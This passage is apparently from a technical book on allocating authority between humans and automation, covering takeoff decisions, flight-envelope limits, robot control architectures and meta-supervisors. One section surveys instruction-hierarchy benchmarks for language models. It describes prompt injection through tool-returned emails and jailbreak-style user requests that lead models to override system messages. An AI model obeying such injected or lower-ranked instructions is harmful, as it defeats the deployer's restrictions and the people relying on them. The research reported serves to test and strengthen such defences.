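Automatic braking removes the last factor. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the warning prevents about 66 percent of such accidents and automatic braking about 94 percent. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the brakes work and are enough to avoid the collision.

A warning system and an automatic braking system produce false alarms equally often if they use the same detector. A needless warning annoys the driver, but needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Waiting longer would let the computer collect more information and make fewer mistakes, but it would also leave the driver less time to respond to a warning. Automatic braking loses less by waiting because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. Designers can't choose between the two systems from the probabilities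 of error alone, because they also have to compare the harm of an accident with the harm of needless braking.

### Authority that shifts during a takeoff

Inagaki's best-known argument takes those drawbacks into account. An aircraft is accelerating along the runway when an alert indicates an engine failure. The pilot can continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing, or reject the takeoff and stop. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and otherwise continue. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

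The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. In Inagaki's model, the sensor can give a false alert and the pilot can misread the situation. A burst tyre or a bird strike, for instance, can produce symptoms like those of engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is true. The consequences of a wrong or late decision vary with the situation.

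The designer next calculates the *conditional expected loss* for each way of assigning authority by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability once the alert has sounded, then adding the results. The designer chooses the assignment with the smallest total. Raja Parasuraman and Evan Byrne, in a 2002 chapter excerpted by Taylor & Francis, compare Inagaki's 1999 analysis with one that Sheridan and Parasuraman published in 2000. The 2000 analysis included only the accuracy of decisions, while Inagaki's also included the time limit for a response.

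In Inagaki's model, it is best for authority to shift between the pilot and the computer rather than stay permanently with either. The pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

At low speed, the pilot can take a moment to check the alert and still stop on the runway, so the computer's faster reaction gains little and the pilot may catch a false alert. Near V1, the same delay can make the stop begin too late, and the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. A computer can act on a false alert, but it reacts without that delay. A rule that always favours the pilot or always favours the computer is therefore worse at some speeds than one that switches between them. The proof depends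 on the model's assumptions and does not give a single switching speed for every aircraft.

Someone who wants to keep the pilot in charge might improve the display instead. The message "Engine failure" requires one action before V1 and the opposite action after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" beside it. But in his 1999 experiment with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority shifted to the computer. The proposal also gives the computer more authority than it appears to, because the computer has already made most of the decision when it shows "Abort", although the pilot can still refuse.

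A computer that follows the rule can still do the wrong thing, because V1 may be wrong. On slippery runways, the usual calculations often set V1 equal to the ground minimum control speed, a limit that manufacturers establish during certification. Huijbrechts, Koolstra and Mulder, at Delft University of Technology, argue from a model that continuing the takeoff at that speed after an engine failure is unsafe in a strong crosswind or on a slippery runway. An automatic system using that V1 would make the same mistake every time, while a pilot who can feel the aircraft sliding might notice the problem.

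### A worked threshold

A smaller calculation than Inagaki's, with invented figures, shows why the answer changes. Suppose an alarm is true with probability p. If it is true, the person copes in time with probability h, and a machine that takes over fails with probability m. Let L be the loss from an accident and c the loss from a needless intervention.

If the machine leaves the matter to the person, the expected loss is p(1 − h)L, because an accident happens only when the alarm is true and the person does not cope. If the machine acts, the expected loss is pmL + (1 − p)c, where the first part comes from true alarms that the machine mishandles and the second from false alarms. The machine should act when its loss is smaller, which means when

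p(1 − h − m)L > (1 − p)c

With h = 0.6, m = 0.05, L = 1000 and c = 20, the left side is 350p and the right side is 20(1 − p). They are equal at p = 20/370, or about 0.054. The machine should therefore act even though about 94 of every 100 alarms at that threshold are false, because the loss from an accident is fifty times the loss from a needless intervention.

The threshold rises as the person becomes more capable:

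| Probability that the person copes (h) | Machine should act if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 | 0.054 |
| 0.8 | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 0.286 |
| 0.95 or more | never |

It changes slowly while h is low and steeply as h approaches 1 − m, the point where the person is as reliable as the machine. At or above that point, the machine should not act, however trustworthy the alarm. An error in h therefore matters most when the person is nearly as reliable as the machine.

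On the runway, h falls as the aircraft approaches V1. At low speed, if the pilot copes 97 percent of the time, no alarm justifies a takeover. Near V1, h might be only 0.2, but a needless stop is also more dangerous, so c might rise to 300. The threshold is then 300/1050, or about 0.29. The machine should take over in that case, but only on a much more reliable alarm than the original figures required.

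The formula assumes that the person never intervenes needlessly, which favors the person. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, describes an inadvertent rejected takeoff in a Boeing 777 as an action slip, a kind of error in which, for example, a habitual action replaces the intended one. If the person also reacts to a fraction f of false alarms at the same cost, the right side becomes (1 − p)(1 − f)c. With f = 0.5 and the original figures, the threshold falls from 0.054 to 0.028.

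Another assumption is that p is known. Its value depends on how rare the danger is as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, about 9 percent of its alarms are true, which is enough for the machine to act. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 1 percent are true, and the machine should not act. A designer who tests the detector mostly on dangerous situations will overestimate p and give the machine too much authority.

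The formula also treats h as a fixed property of the person, although the machine can change it. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) reports an experiment with 20 students and a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently. When the vehicle ahead braked hard, an alert told the driver to take over. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to sound, and the drivers, who had come to rely on it, responded significantly later. If a designer measures h after reliance has made people worse at coping without the machine, the lower value seems to justify giving the machine still more authority. The formula also counts only the occasions when an alarm sounds, so it misses the accidents that slower drivers have when the detector fails.

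Japanese regulators worried that drivers would rely too much on automatic emergency brakes. According to Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, this worry led to systems that reduced the damage of a collision instead of trying to avoid it. Inagaki doubted that the worry applied to brakes that work only in emergencies, because drivers rarely see them work and a few seconds of automatic braking free no useful time for anything else. That seems plausible, but he offers it as an argument, not an experimental result.

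### Limits a pilot can and cannot push through

Some automation restricts what a person can command without taking over the whole task. A *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely, and computers can stop the pilot from leaving it. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, where computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, the normal limits are 67 degrees of bank and 2.5 times the force of gravity, and the pilot cannot exceed them however far they move the stick. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel resists when the bank passes about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

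Inagaki and Sheridan call these two kinds of restraint *hard protection* and *soft protection*, and analyse them for a driver who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. Hard protection ignores the steering input for a while. Soft protection stiffens the wheel, but the driver can overcome the resistance. If the computer is right to intervene, hard protection always prevents the lane change, while soft protection does so only if the driver gives up. If the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a proper manoeuvre that a determined driver could complete under soft protection.

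The choice between hard and soft protection depends on whether the driver or the computer is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose, again with invented figures, that under soft protection a mistaken driver gives up 80 percent of the time and a driver who is right pushes through 90 percent of the time. Let q be the probability that the computer is right in a disagreement. If both kinds of error are equally bad, hard protection is better when 0.2q > 0.9(1 − q), which means when q exceeds about 0.82. The computer's overall accuracy is the wrong figure for q, because disagreements may cluster in unusual conditions that the designer did not foresee.

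In an emergency, the main advantage of a hard limit is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back without judging how much is too much. But the limit depends on correct sensor data. Airbus's computers remove some of the protections when they lose data they need, and if a sensor fault goes undetected, the limit can prevent the right manoeuvre.

Defenders of soft limits can point to the Boeing 747 that dived from 41,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985, after an engine failed and the captain disconnected the autopilot. He regained control at 9,500 feet, in a recovery that subjected the airframe to about 5 g. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have allowed half that. But we can't tell from this incident whether a gentler recovery would have failed, and a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

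People also seem to resent hard limits more than other interventions. In simulator experiments with a computer that made no errors, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, although it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept help with what they have failed to do but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. Inagaki and Moray (1999) found it unclear whether people would accept authority that shifts with the situation, though they trusted the automation more when it was more reliable. Because drivers may switch off a system they dislike, a soft limit may save more lives in use even if a hard one does better in mathematical models.

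### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, are concentrating on a target, or have mistaken which way is up. The *automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Auto-GCAS) predicts such crashes. Inagaki, drawing on a 1999 account, describes a design in which the computer first gives a "pull up" warning. If the pilot responds aggressively, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies a recovery.

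The US Air Force began fielding Auto-GCAS on the F-16 in 2014, and by the early 2020s officials credited it with saving more than ten pilots. The count is persuasive because an unconscious pilot close to the ground has almost no other chance of surviving. But there is no comparison group, and some of the pilots might have recovered unaided. A fair assessment would also need to include how often the system took over needlessly and how many crashes it failed to prevent.

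This takeover is easy to justify largely because it happens very late. The system waits until a pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up. By then p is higher, because fewer of the remaining pilots are alert, and h is close to zero. If h falls from 0.6 to 0.05 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.054 to 0.022. Waiting too long would eventually raise m, since a recovery needs room, so the designer has to choose a moment when the pilot has probably run out of time to recover but the machine can still do it.

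The pilot can override an automatic recovery. This lets a conscious pilot stop a recovery triggered by a false alarm, and it hardly reduces safety in the case that matters most, because an unconscious pilot cannot override anything. The remaining danger is that a conscious but disoriented pilot will cancel a correct recovery. The pilot therefore formally has final authority, but in practice the machine has it when the pilot cannot act. A system can let the machine start a recovery without permission and still let the human override it.

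### Answering for what somebody else controls

The main objection to machine authority is that a person may have to answer for an outcome she could not control, so whoever answers for the outcome should have the last word. Under American aviation rules, as Pritchett pointed out, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight however much automation is in use, and this applies to remote pilots too. A pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but she cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic also requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If a computer locks the steering and causes a collision, the driver may be blamed for a decision she had no power to reverse.

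Inagaki and Sheridan reply that formal authority is little use to an operator who has no time to exercise it. They doubt it is wise to blame her in such a case merely because she had full authority. If she can handle only 5 percent of true emergencies, leaving her in charge makes her answerable for the 95 percent she can't handle. Giving her full authority on paper hides this gap between control and responsibility but doesn't close it. Testers can measure such gaps before a system enters service.

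Another reply relies on consent. Inagaki argues that automation may act without an order if the operator has approved such life-saving actions in advance. This suits a fighter pilot who has trained with the system and knows when it will intervene better than it suits a motorist who may never have read the manual. The motorist also cannot consent for the driver behind her, who may suffer if the motorist's car brakes for no reason.

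Moving authority without moving responsibility is unfair, as the objection says, but that is not a reason to leave authority with a person who cannot use it. Responsibility can also move, to the company that built the machine or the organisation that chose its settings, though this may be hard in practice. Al-Qaddoumi and colleagues at the University of York discuss a "responsibility gap" in safety-critical systems that use machine learning, where it is difficult to hold developers and manufacturers responsible for the system's behaviour. If the law excuses the operator without making anyone else responsible, an injured person may have nobody to hold to account.

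Who is held responsible also affects where the threshold is set. Suppose a manufacturer bears the full loss from needless interventions but only a tenth of the loss from accidents that its machine could have prevented, because the operator is blamed for the rest. In the worked example, the manufacturer's L falls from 1000 to 100, and the threshold that minimises its losses rises from 0.054 to about 0.36. The machine would then not intervene on an alarm with a 20 percent chance of being true, even though intervening would reduce the total expected loss. Before accepting a threshold, a reviewer should ask who chose L and c, and who would bear those losses.

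## Settling conflicts by fixed priority: the subsumption architecture and its rivals

The simplest way to carry out a designer's decision about who should prevail in a conflict is a fixed order of priority. The designer ranks the sources of commands in advance, and the machine obeys the highest-ranked source that is currently sending one. Brooks (1986) used this idea in the *subsumption architecture*, described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*.

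Most robot builders at the time arranged their programs in a chain. One program turned sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, another used the model to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that planning was so slow that the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot carried out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances, and researchers sometimes had to chase it to reach the emergency stop button.

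Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything. Level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it explore by heading for distant places that look reachable. He listed five more levels, up to reasoning about how objects behave, but in 1986 he had finished only levels 0 and 1 and started on level 2. The builder debugs level 0 thoroughly, never alters it again, and adds level 1 on top. Level 1 reads some of level 0's data and sometimes replaces its signals, while level 0 keeps running as before.

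### Wires that replace or block signals

Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires. A module is a *finite state machine*, a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when, for example, a message arrives or a delay runs out. The modules share no memory and do not acknowledge messages. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites an unread one.

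A higher layer can interfere with a lower one through *suppression* or *inhibition*. Suppression replaces a module's usual input with the higher layer's message and blocks the usual messages for a fixed time. Inhibition blocks all of a module's output for a fixed time without replacing it. The designer sets the time limit at each junction. Brooks's code sets it to 20.0, with no unit given, at the junction where level 1 takes over the steering.

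Because of the time limit, a higher layer keeps control only while it keeps sending messages. If it stops, the lower layer's messages get through again once the time runs out.

### One obstacle, signal by signal

Suppose a robot with levels 0 and 1 is crossing a laboratory, and a chair stands ahead of it, slightly to the left.

1. The Sonar module filters the readings from twelve range sensors and produces a map of the obstacles around the robot.
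2. The Feelforce module treats each detected point as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces together, and the total pushes the robot back and to the right.
3. Runaway, a level 0 module, converts that force into a command to move away and sends it to the Turn module.
4. Wander, a level 1 module, picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid, also in level 1, treats the heading as a pull and adds it to the force from the chair. The result points roughly where Wander's heading did, but passes to the right of the chair.
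5. Avoid sends this command to Turn's input, where it suppresses Runaway's command.
6. Turn rotates the robot and passes the command on to the Forward module, which drives the robot ahead.
7. A person steps into the robot's path. The Collide module finds an object dead ahead on the map and sends a halt message to Forward, which stops the robot.
8. Forward reports how far the wheels have turned. That message resets Turn, which can then accept a new command from Avoid, or from Runaway if Avoid has been silent for longer than the time limit.

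The seventh step shows that this design sets priority for each wire rather than for whole layers. Avoid takes priority over Runaway at Turn's input, but nothing in the higher layers interferes with the halt wire, so level 0 can stop a movement that level 1 commanded. A reviewer therefore has to check each junction separately.

In the fourth step, Avoid adds the heading and the force together instead of giving one priority over the other. This can produce a stalemate. When a sensor error led level 2 to choose a goal on the far side of a wall, the robot usually stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, because Avoid ignores very small movements and so sent no command. Another module, Whenlook, then got the robot moving again, since it starts a search for a new destination whenever the robot has been idle for a few seconds, regardless of why it stopped.

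Brooks reports that the robot ran for several hours without hitting anything, although the people serving as moving obstacles took care to move slowly. With only level 0 running, two people could herd it through a doorway. These tests show that the wiring works, but they don't measure how safe the robot is.

### The operator as a layer

The robot inspecting the damaged wall could use the same kind of wiring, with the joystick as one more source of messages. The operator needs the camera within 30 centimetres of the wall, but the avoidance program keeps the robot 50 centimetres away.

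If the designer gives the joystick priority over avoidance, the joystick's messages suppress the avoidance program's commands to the wheels. The operator can then take the camera to 30 centimetres, but she can also drive it into the wall. To hold the robot still at 30 centimetres, the joystick has to keep sending a "stay" message even when she is not moving it. Otherwise the suppression runs out and the program backs the robot away during the inspection.

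The time limit also determines what happens if the radio link fails. Suppose the robot is 40 centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 centimetres per second when the link fails, and the wheels keep following the last command. With a two-second limit, the program takes over when the robot is 20 centimetres from the wall, but with a five-second limit, the robot hits the wall one second before the program would take over.

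If the designer puts the joystick below avoidance, the avoidance program suppresses the operator's messages whenever it detects something within 50 centimetres. This prevents her from hitting any obstacle the sensors detect, but also from examining the crack. If a faulty sensor reports obstacles on every side, she cannot drive the robot out. If the program crashes, it stops sending messages, so her commands reach the wheels with no protection, and she may have no sign that anything has changed.

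If a higher layer in a subsumption design fails silently, the robot stays safe only if the layer below is safe by itself. Obstacle avoidance is a safer fallback than joystick control, which argues for putting avoidance at the bottom, where the joystick can override it. Putting avoidance on top protects the robot from the operator's mistakes, but not from a crash in the avoidance program. A designer who wants it on top can have it send an "all clear" message several times a second and make the wheels stop when the messages stop.

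A halt wire like Brooks's could make this robot work better. The joystick could suppress the program that keeps the robot 50 centimetres from the wall, but not a separate halt signal that stops the wheels at 15 centimetres. The operator would get her view, and the robot would stop before it touched the wall. This works only if the 50 centimetres was a comfortable margin for avoiding contact. If the designer chose that distance because loose masonry might fall on the robot, the goals still conflict and somebody has to decide between them.

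### What a fixed order gains and where it fails

A fixed order of priority is fast because the robot does not have to work out whose command to follow. Gat remembers such robots moving quickly around the laboratory while robots that relied on planning were still working out their plans. Nobody has to keep a central model up to date either. *Planning in Subsumption Architectures* (Chalfant, 1994) lists graceful degradation among the benefits, meaning that the system loses abilities gradually as parts fail. A short order of priority also helps the human operator because a designer can explain it in a sentence.

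Doing without a model also has drawbacks. Chalfant points out that such a robot cannot anticipate the effect of an action and has to wait until its sensors register it, which slows its reactions. The sensors can also miss a smooth wall, which can reflect sound away from the robot so that no echo returns. Gat suggests that a robot could sometimes avoid this mistake by remembering a recently detected wall and assuming that it is still there. An avoidance layer without memory would issue no command in that case, perhaps while the operator was relying on it.

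A more basic weakness is that the right order can change with the situation. Brooks recognised this with the example of a robot inspecting railway track, which should put getting off the track first when a train is coming. A fixed order can handle that case if the top layer detects trains and does nothing the rest of the time. The wall example is harder to handle, because the operator should perhaps prevail when she is examining the crack, and the program when she is looking at another screen with her hand still on the stick. The operator and the program may send the same signals in both situations, and then no fixed ranking can be right in both.

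Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone experimented with the architecture and reported in 1991 that a low-level behaviour should sometimes override a higher one. In passages that Gat quotes, they also complain that calling one behaviour higher than another was sometimes artificial. Their main complaint was that the upper layers interfere with the inner workings of the lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had presented it as an advantage that the lower layers never need to change, but Hartley and Pipitone's experience suggests that builders may also be unable to change them.

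The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of modules. Five modules make 10 pairs that could interfere, and ten make 45. Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans from offices, had one interaction that its builders overlooked. When Herbert reached for a can, its arm blocked its camera. According to Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, the behaviour that searched for cans would then have taken over from the one that picked them up, and the robot could never have retrieved the can. The builders added a timer that let one behaviour switch others off for a while. Gat found no record that Herbert ever completed a retrieval without a fault, though he acknowledges that its task was much more ambitious than those of the more reliable robots he compares it with.

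Fixed priority also means that when Avoid's command replaces Runaway's, nothing of Runaway's command reaches the wheels. Brooks's robot still steered around chairs because he had fed the same obstacle forces into Avoid, so level 1 repeated much of level 0's work. A joystick cannot take obstacle forces into account, so when it suppresses the avoidance program, the robot gets no help in choosing between two directions that would suit the operator equally well, even if one leads past an obstacle.

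### How other designs choose who prevails

Bryson compared four families of architecture for robots and software agents by looking at how their users changed them over about fifteen years. She concluded that a capable agent needs modules, an explicit, ordered way to select actions, and a separate monitor that can shift its attention when something unexpected happens. Subsumption is strong on modules and quick reactions but weak on ordering actions. Bryson acknowledges that a history like this is limited evidence, since a useless feature can spread along with a successful program.

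She also reviews experiments that directly compared ways of choosing between behaviours. In 1993 Tyrrell built a simulated world in which a small animal had to eat, keep warm, sleep at home at night, escape two kinds of predator and mate as often as possible. Each life lasted up to ten days, with thousands of decisions a day. The designs that organised behaviours in a hierarchy all did substantially better than one by Maes that had no hierarchy. The best of them let every behaviour contribute to the final decision.

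Bryson later tested her own design in the same world. It gave control to the highest-ranked drive that had passed a threshold, and it did significantly better than Tyrrell's designs. She argues that a simple design makes good settings easier to find, and that this outweighs the benefit of letting every behaviour contribute. The result comes from one simulated world and from the designer of the winning system. It also supports a particular kind of priority, in which a high-ranked drive competes for control only when it is urgent.

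By the early 1990s, several groups of robot engineers had changed the order of priority in another way, with designs that had three layers. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 1995) describes one that became known as 3T. Its bottom layer contains *skills*, such as grasping a handle, which connect sensors directly to motors. A *sequencer* in the middle switches sets of skills on and off, and a planner at the top works out which tasks to do and when. In one example, a robot has to attach itself to a ship's hull. If the hull is ferrous, the sequencer switches on the skill that attaches by magnet. Otherwise, it switches on the skill that grips.

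A sequencer addresses the problem that the right priority order changes, because the designer can write a different arrangement of skills for each situation. For the damaged wall, the sequencer could have an inspection routine. When the operator marks a wall as her target and the robot is moving slowly, the routine would switch off the skill that keeps the robot 50 centimetres from obstacles and switch on one that stops it at 15. It would reverse the change when the inspection ended. But someone has to describe each situation beforehand, and the robot has to recognise it. If the robot wrongly stays in the inspection routine, it will drive past every other obstacle with a margin of 15 centimetres.

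In 3T the human is mostly a supervisor who sets goals at the top layer. On a robotic wheelchair that used parts of the architecture, the user could press a button to start a hallway-following skill. The planner can also treat a person as an "uncontrolled agent" who might undo one of the plan's conditions, and add steps to prevent this. That makes sense for a bystander who might walk into the robot's workspace. If the designer treated the operator this way, the planner would add steps to counter the person the robot is supposed to obey.

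Some priorities stay fixed even in three-layer designs. Gat's robot Alfred always ran one safety routine, whichever behaviours its sequencer had selected. The routine slowed the robot near obstacles, stopped it when one came too close and backed it up after a collision. Separate code steered the robot away from obstacles on its left or right. When an obstacle was directly ahead, this code did not turn the robot, because the bottom layer had no information about which side was better. The sequencer made that choice. At a 1993 robot contest, only Alfred completed an event that involved finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it.

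### Averaging and voting

Alfred's obstacle directly ahead is also the case in which averaging fails, because averaging relies on the options between two good options being good too. Suppose one module asks for a turn of 20 degrees to the left (−20) and another for 20 degrees to the right (+20). Either turn would clear the obstacle, but their average is 0, so the robot drives straight into it.

Averaging also discards information, because each module reports only its favourite option. The Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, or *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997), avoids both problems by having modules vote on every option. Each module scores each steering direction from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). An arbiter multiplies each score by the module's weight, adds up the results for each direction and chooses the direction with the highest total. A remote operator can take part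 as one of the modules. The direction she asks for gets her highest score, and the scores fall off on either side of it.

In this invented example, the operator and the avoidance program vote on five directions, with an obstacle straight ahead. The operator's votes have a weight of 0.4 and the program's 0.6.

| Direction (degrees) | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's score | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
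| Avoidance program's score | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | 0.48 | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The total for +20 is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60, which is the highest, so the robot turns right. If the operator had fixed priority, it would drive straight ahead into the obstacle. If the avoidance program had fixed priority, −20 and +20 would tie, and the robot might turn left although the operator prefers the right. The vote uses the program's scores to rule out the middle and the operator's to choose the side. (A priority rule that consulted the operator only to break ties would make the same choice here.)

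The result depends on the weights. If the operator's weight is w and the program's is 1 − w, the totals for the three directions that can win are:

+20: 0.8 − 0.5w

+10: 0.2 + 0.6w

0: 2w − 1

The robot turns 20 degrees if w is below about 0.55 and 10 degrees if w is between about 0.55 and 0.86. Above 0.86, it drives straight into the obstacle, even though the avoidance program gives that direction the lowest possible score. Adding more modules that favour going straight has the same effect as raising w. Voting therefore cannot guarantee that the robot will never take a particular action. A designer who needs that guarantee has to remove the forbidden directions before the arbiter adds up the scores, which restores a fixed priority for that one purpose.

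Voting also requires the designer to invent some of the operator's scores, because a joystick indicates only one of the five directions. If the designer makes these scores fall off equally on both sides, with 0.3 at both −20 and +20, the two directions tie at 0.60. Small changes in the sensor readings could then make the robot swing from one side to the other. DAMN has a module that helps prevent this by voting against reversing the current turn.

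At the damaged wall, voting avoids the useless compromise that averaging would produce, but it cannot satisfy both parties. Suppose the operator scores distances of 30, 40 and 50 centimetres at 1, 0 and 0, because she can judge the crack only from 30. The avoidance program scores them at −1, −0.5 and 1. With weights of 0.4 for the operator and 0.6 for the program, the totals are −0.2, −0.3 and 0.6, so the robot stays at 50 centimetres. If the operator's weight rises above two thirds, 30 centimetres wins instead. When no option suits both, choosing the weights means choosing who prevails, and the people who have to approve that choice may not recognize it in numbers like 0.4 and 0.6.

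DAMN sets some quantities, such as speed, without a vote or an average. Each speed module outputs a maximum speed, and the arbiter takes the lowest. If the operator asks for 50 centimetres per second and the avoidance program's limit near the wall is 10, the robot moves at 10. This works because going slower than a module's limit never breaks that limit. It doesn't work for distance from the wall, because the operator needs the robot close and the avoidance program is designed to keep it far away.

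### Ranked instructions in language models

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have also tried to settle conflicts by rank. A model may receive a system message from the company that deploys it, requests from a user and text returned by a tool such as a web search. Some add levels, such as one for a developer's instructions between the system's and the user's. Wallace and colleagues formalised this approach as the *instruction hierarchy*, in which a higher-ranked instruction should prevail over a conflicting lower-ranked one.

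The ranking resembles Brooks's layers, but a language model has no junction where one message blocks another. All the instructions arrive as text, and developers train the model to favour the higher-ranked ones. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task of following the ranking into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, working out which remain in force, and producing a response that follows only those. A suppression wire does the whole task mechanically, whereas a language model can fail at any step, for example by identifying the right instruction and then following the other one.

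In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), eight models followed a single instruction at least 94 percent of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the system message and the user gave opposing instructions, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10 to 96 percent across models. So the failures to follow the system message did not come from an inability to follow the instructions.

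A high share does not prove that a model respects the ranking, because the model may favour one instruction over the other wherever they appear. The study checked this by also putting both instructions in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed the system's instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came in the system message than when both were in the user's message. The difference was 20 points for gpt-oss-20b and 19 for Gemma-4-E4B. The other five models showed no benefit from the system message, and some followed the instruction less often when it was placed there. The three models that did benefit are fairly small and anyone can download them, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models.

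*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In one kind of test, the system message forbids a word such as "example", and the user either asks the model to say it or asks for "a couple of examples". In another, the user asks for a summary of recent emails, and the email tool returns text containing an instruction. On average, the models followed the system's instruction over the user's in 84.6 percent of tests and the user's over the tool's in 69.6 percent. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. The tests did not include a separate developer level.

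McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, wrote the tests to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often models break the ranking in ordinary use. But they show that the ranking is much less dependable than a priority fixed by wiring. Adding stricter warnings to the instructions helped some models but not others.

A language model processes lower-ranked instructions together with higher-ranked ones, so the wording of a lower-ranked instruction can also influence which one the model follows. In Brooks's robot, the content of Runaway's message has no effect on whether Avoid suppresses it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal ranking. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, two Llama models almost stopped following the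 system message when the user's request imitated a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions.

Developers can enforce some of these priorities outside the model. In conflicts between system and user, McCauley and colleagues found that compliance was lowest for restrictions on which tools the model may call. Ordinary software can enforce such a restriction by blocking the forbidden call, much as Brooks's halt wire stops the wheels regardless of commands from the higher layers. Restrictions on topic or tone are harder to enforce this way because a simple program cannot reliably recognise when a response has broken them.

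## Settling conflicts by a meta-supervisor

A fixed ranking of commands gives an operator's command the same priority whether she is studying a crack or has looked away with her hand still on the stick. A designer can address this by adding a *meta-supervisor*, an element that supervises both the automation and the operator who supervises it. When the operator's commands conflict with those of the robot's programs, the meta-supervisor examines the situation and decides whose command the robot follows.

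It is unclear who coined the term "meta-supervisor". It does not appear in Sheridan and Nadler's review of accidents, although Sheridan did much to define supervisory control. The review does describe what can happen when nobody close at hand settles conflicts. At the iron and steel plant where accidents clustered between two departments, Sheridan and Nadler attribute the accidents to the number of management levels between the workers and their first common manager. Each extra level made communication harder and added uncertainty and risk.

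The loss of American Black Hawk helicopters to friendly fire over northern Iraq had a similar background. An Army base controlled the helicopters' flights, and an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. The lowest level of command with authority over both bases was above the people making the decisions. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the area to the north thought she was tracking his aircraft too, so he did nothing.

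Both organisations formally had a meta-supervisor, because somebody could have given orders to both sides, but in each case that person was too far from the work to see the conflict in time. A meta-supervisor therefore needs current information about both parties as well as authority over them.

*Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) distinguishes *allocation authority*, roughly the power to decide who does what, from the level of automation. A robot that can drive itself home is highly automated, but if only the operator can start the trip, the operator has all the allocation authority. A meta-supervisor also has allocation authority, and it can do its job without being able to drive.

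### The job, step by step

The ISAE robot's low-battery procedure competed with nine of 13 operators for control of the wheels. Suppose the robot's designers had added a meta-supervisor to settle such conflicts.

1. **Observe every party.** The supervisor reads the battery level, the robot's position, the joystick, the state of the return procedure and some sign of what the operator is looking at. It has to monitor the robot's abilities as well, because, as Chanel and colleagues point out, a narrow camera view or a poor satellite signal can limit a robot's performance.
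2. **Detect the conflict.** Opposed commands are only a warning. If the charge is enough for both goals, the supervisor can schedule one after the other.
3. **Compare outcomes.** If the charge is too low for both, the supervisor estimates what would happen under each party's command and how good or bad that would be.
4. **Choose who prevails.** The decision should include a time limit or an end condition, such as "the operator has the wheels until the charge falls to 15 percent".
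5. **Tell both.** The operator needs a message that gives the reason. The return procedure needs a change of state, because it drives towards base whenever she releases the stick. Unless the supervisor suspends it, a decision in her favour lasts only until she relaxes her hand.
6. **Return control.** Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues describe errors that occur when a person gives control back to a robot that has no record of what she changed or which parts of the task she finished. A supervisor that has been observing both parties can supply that record.

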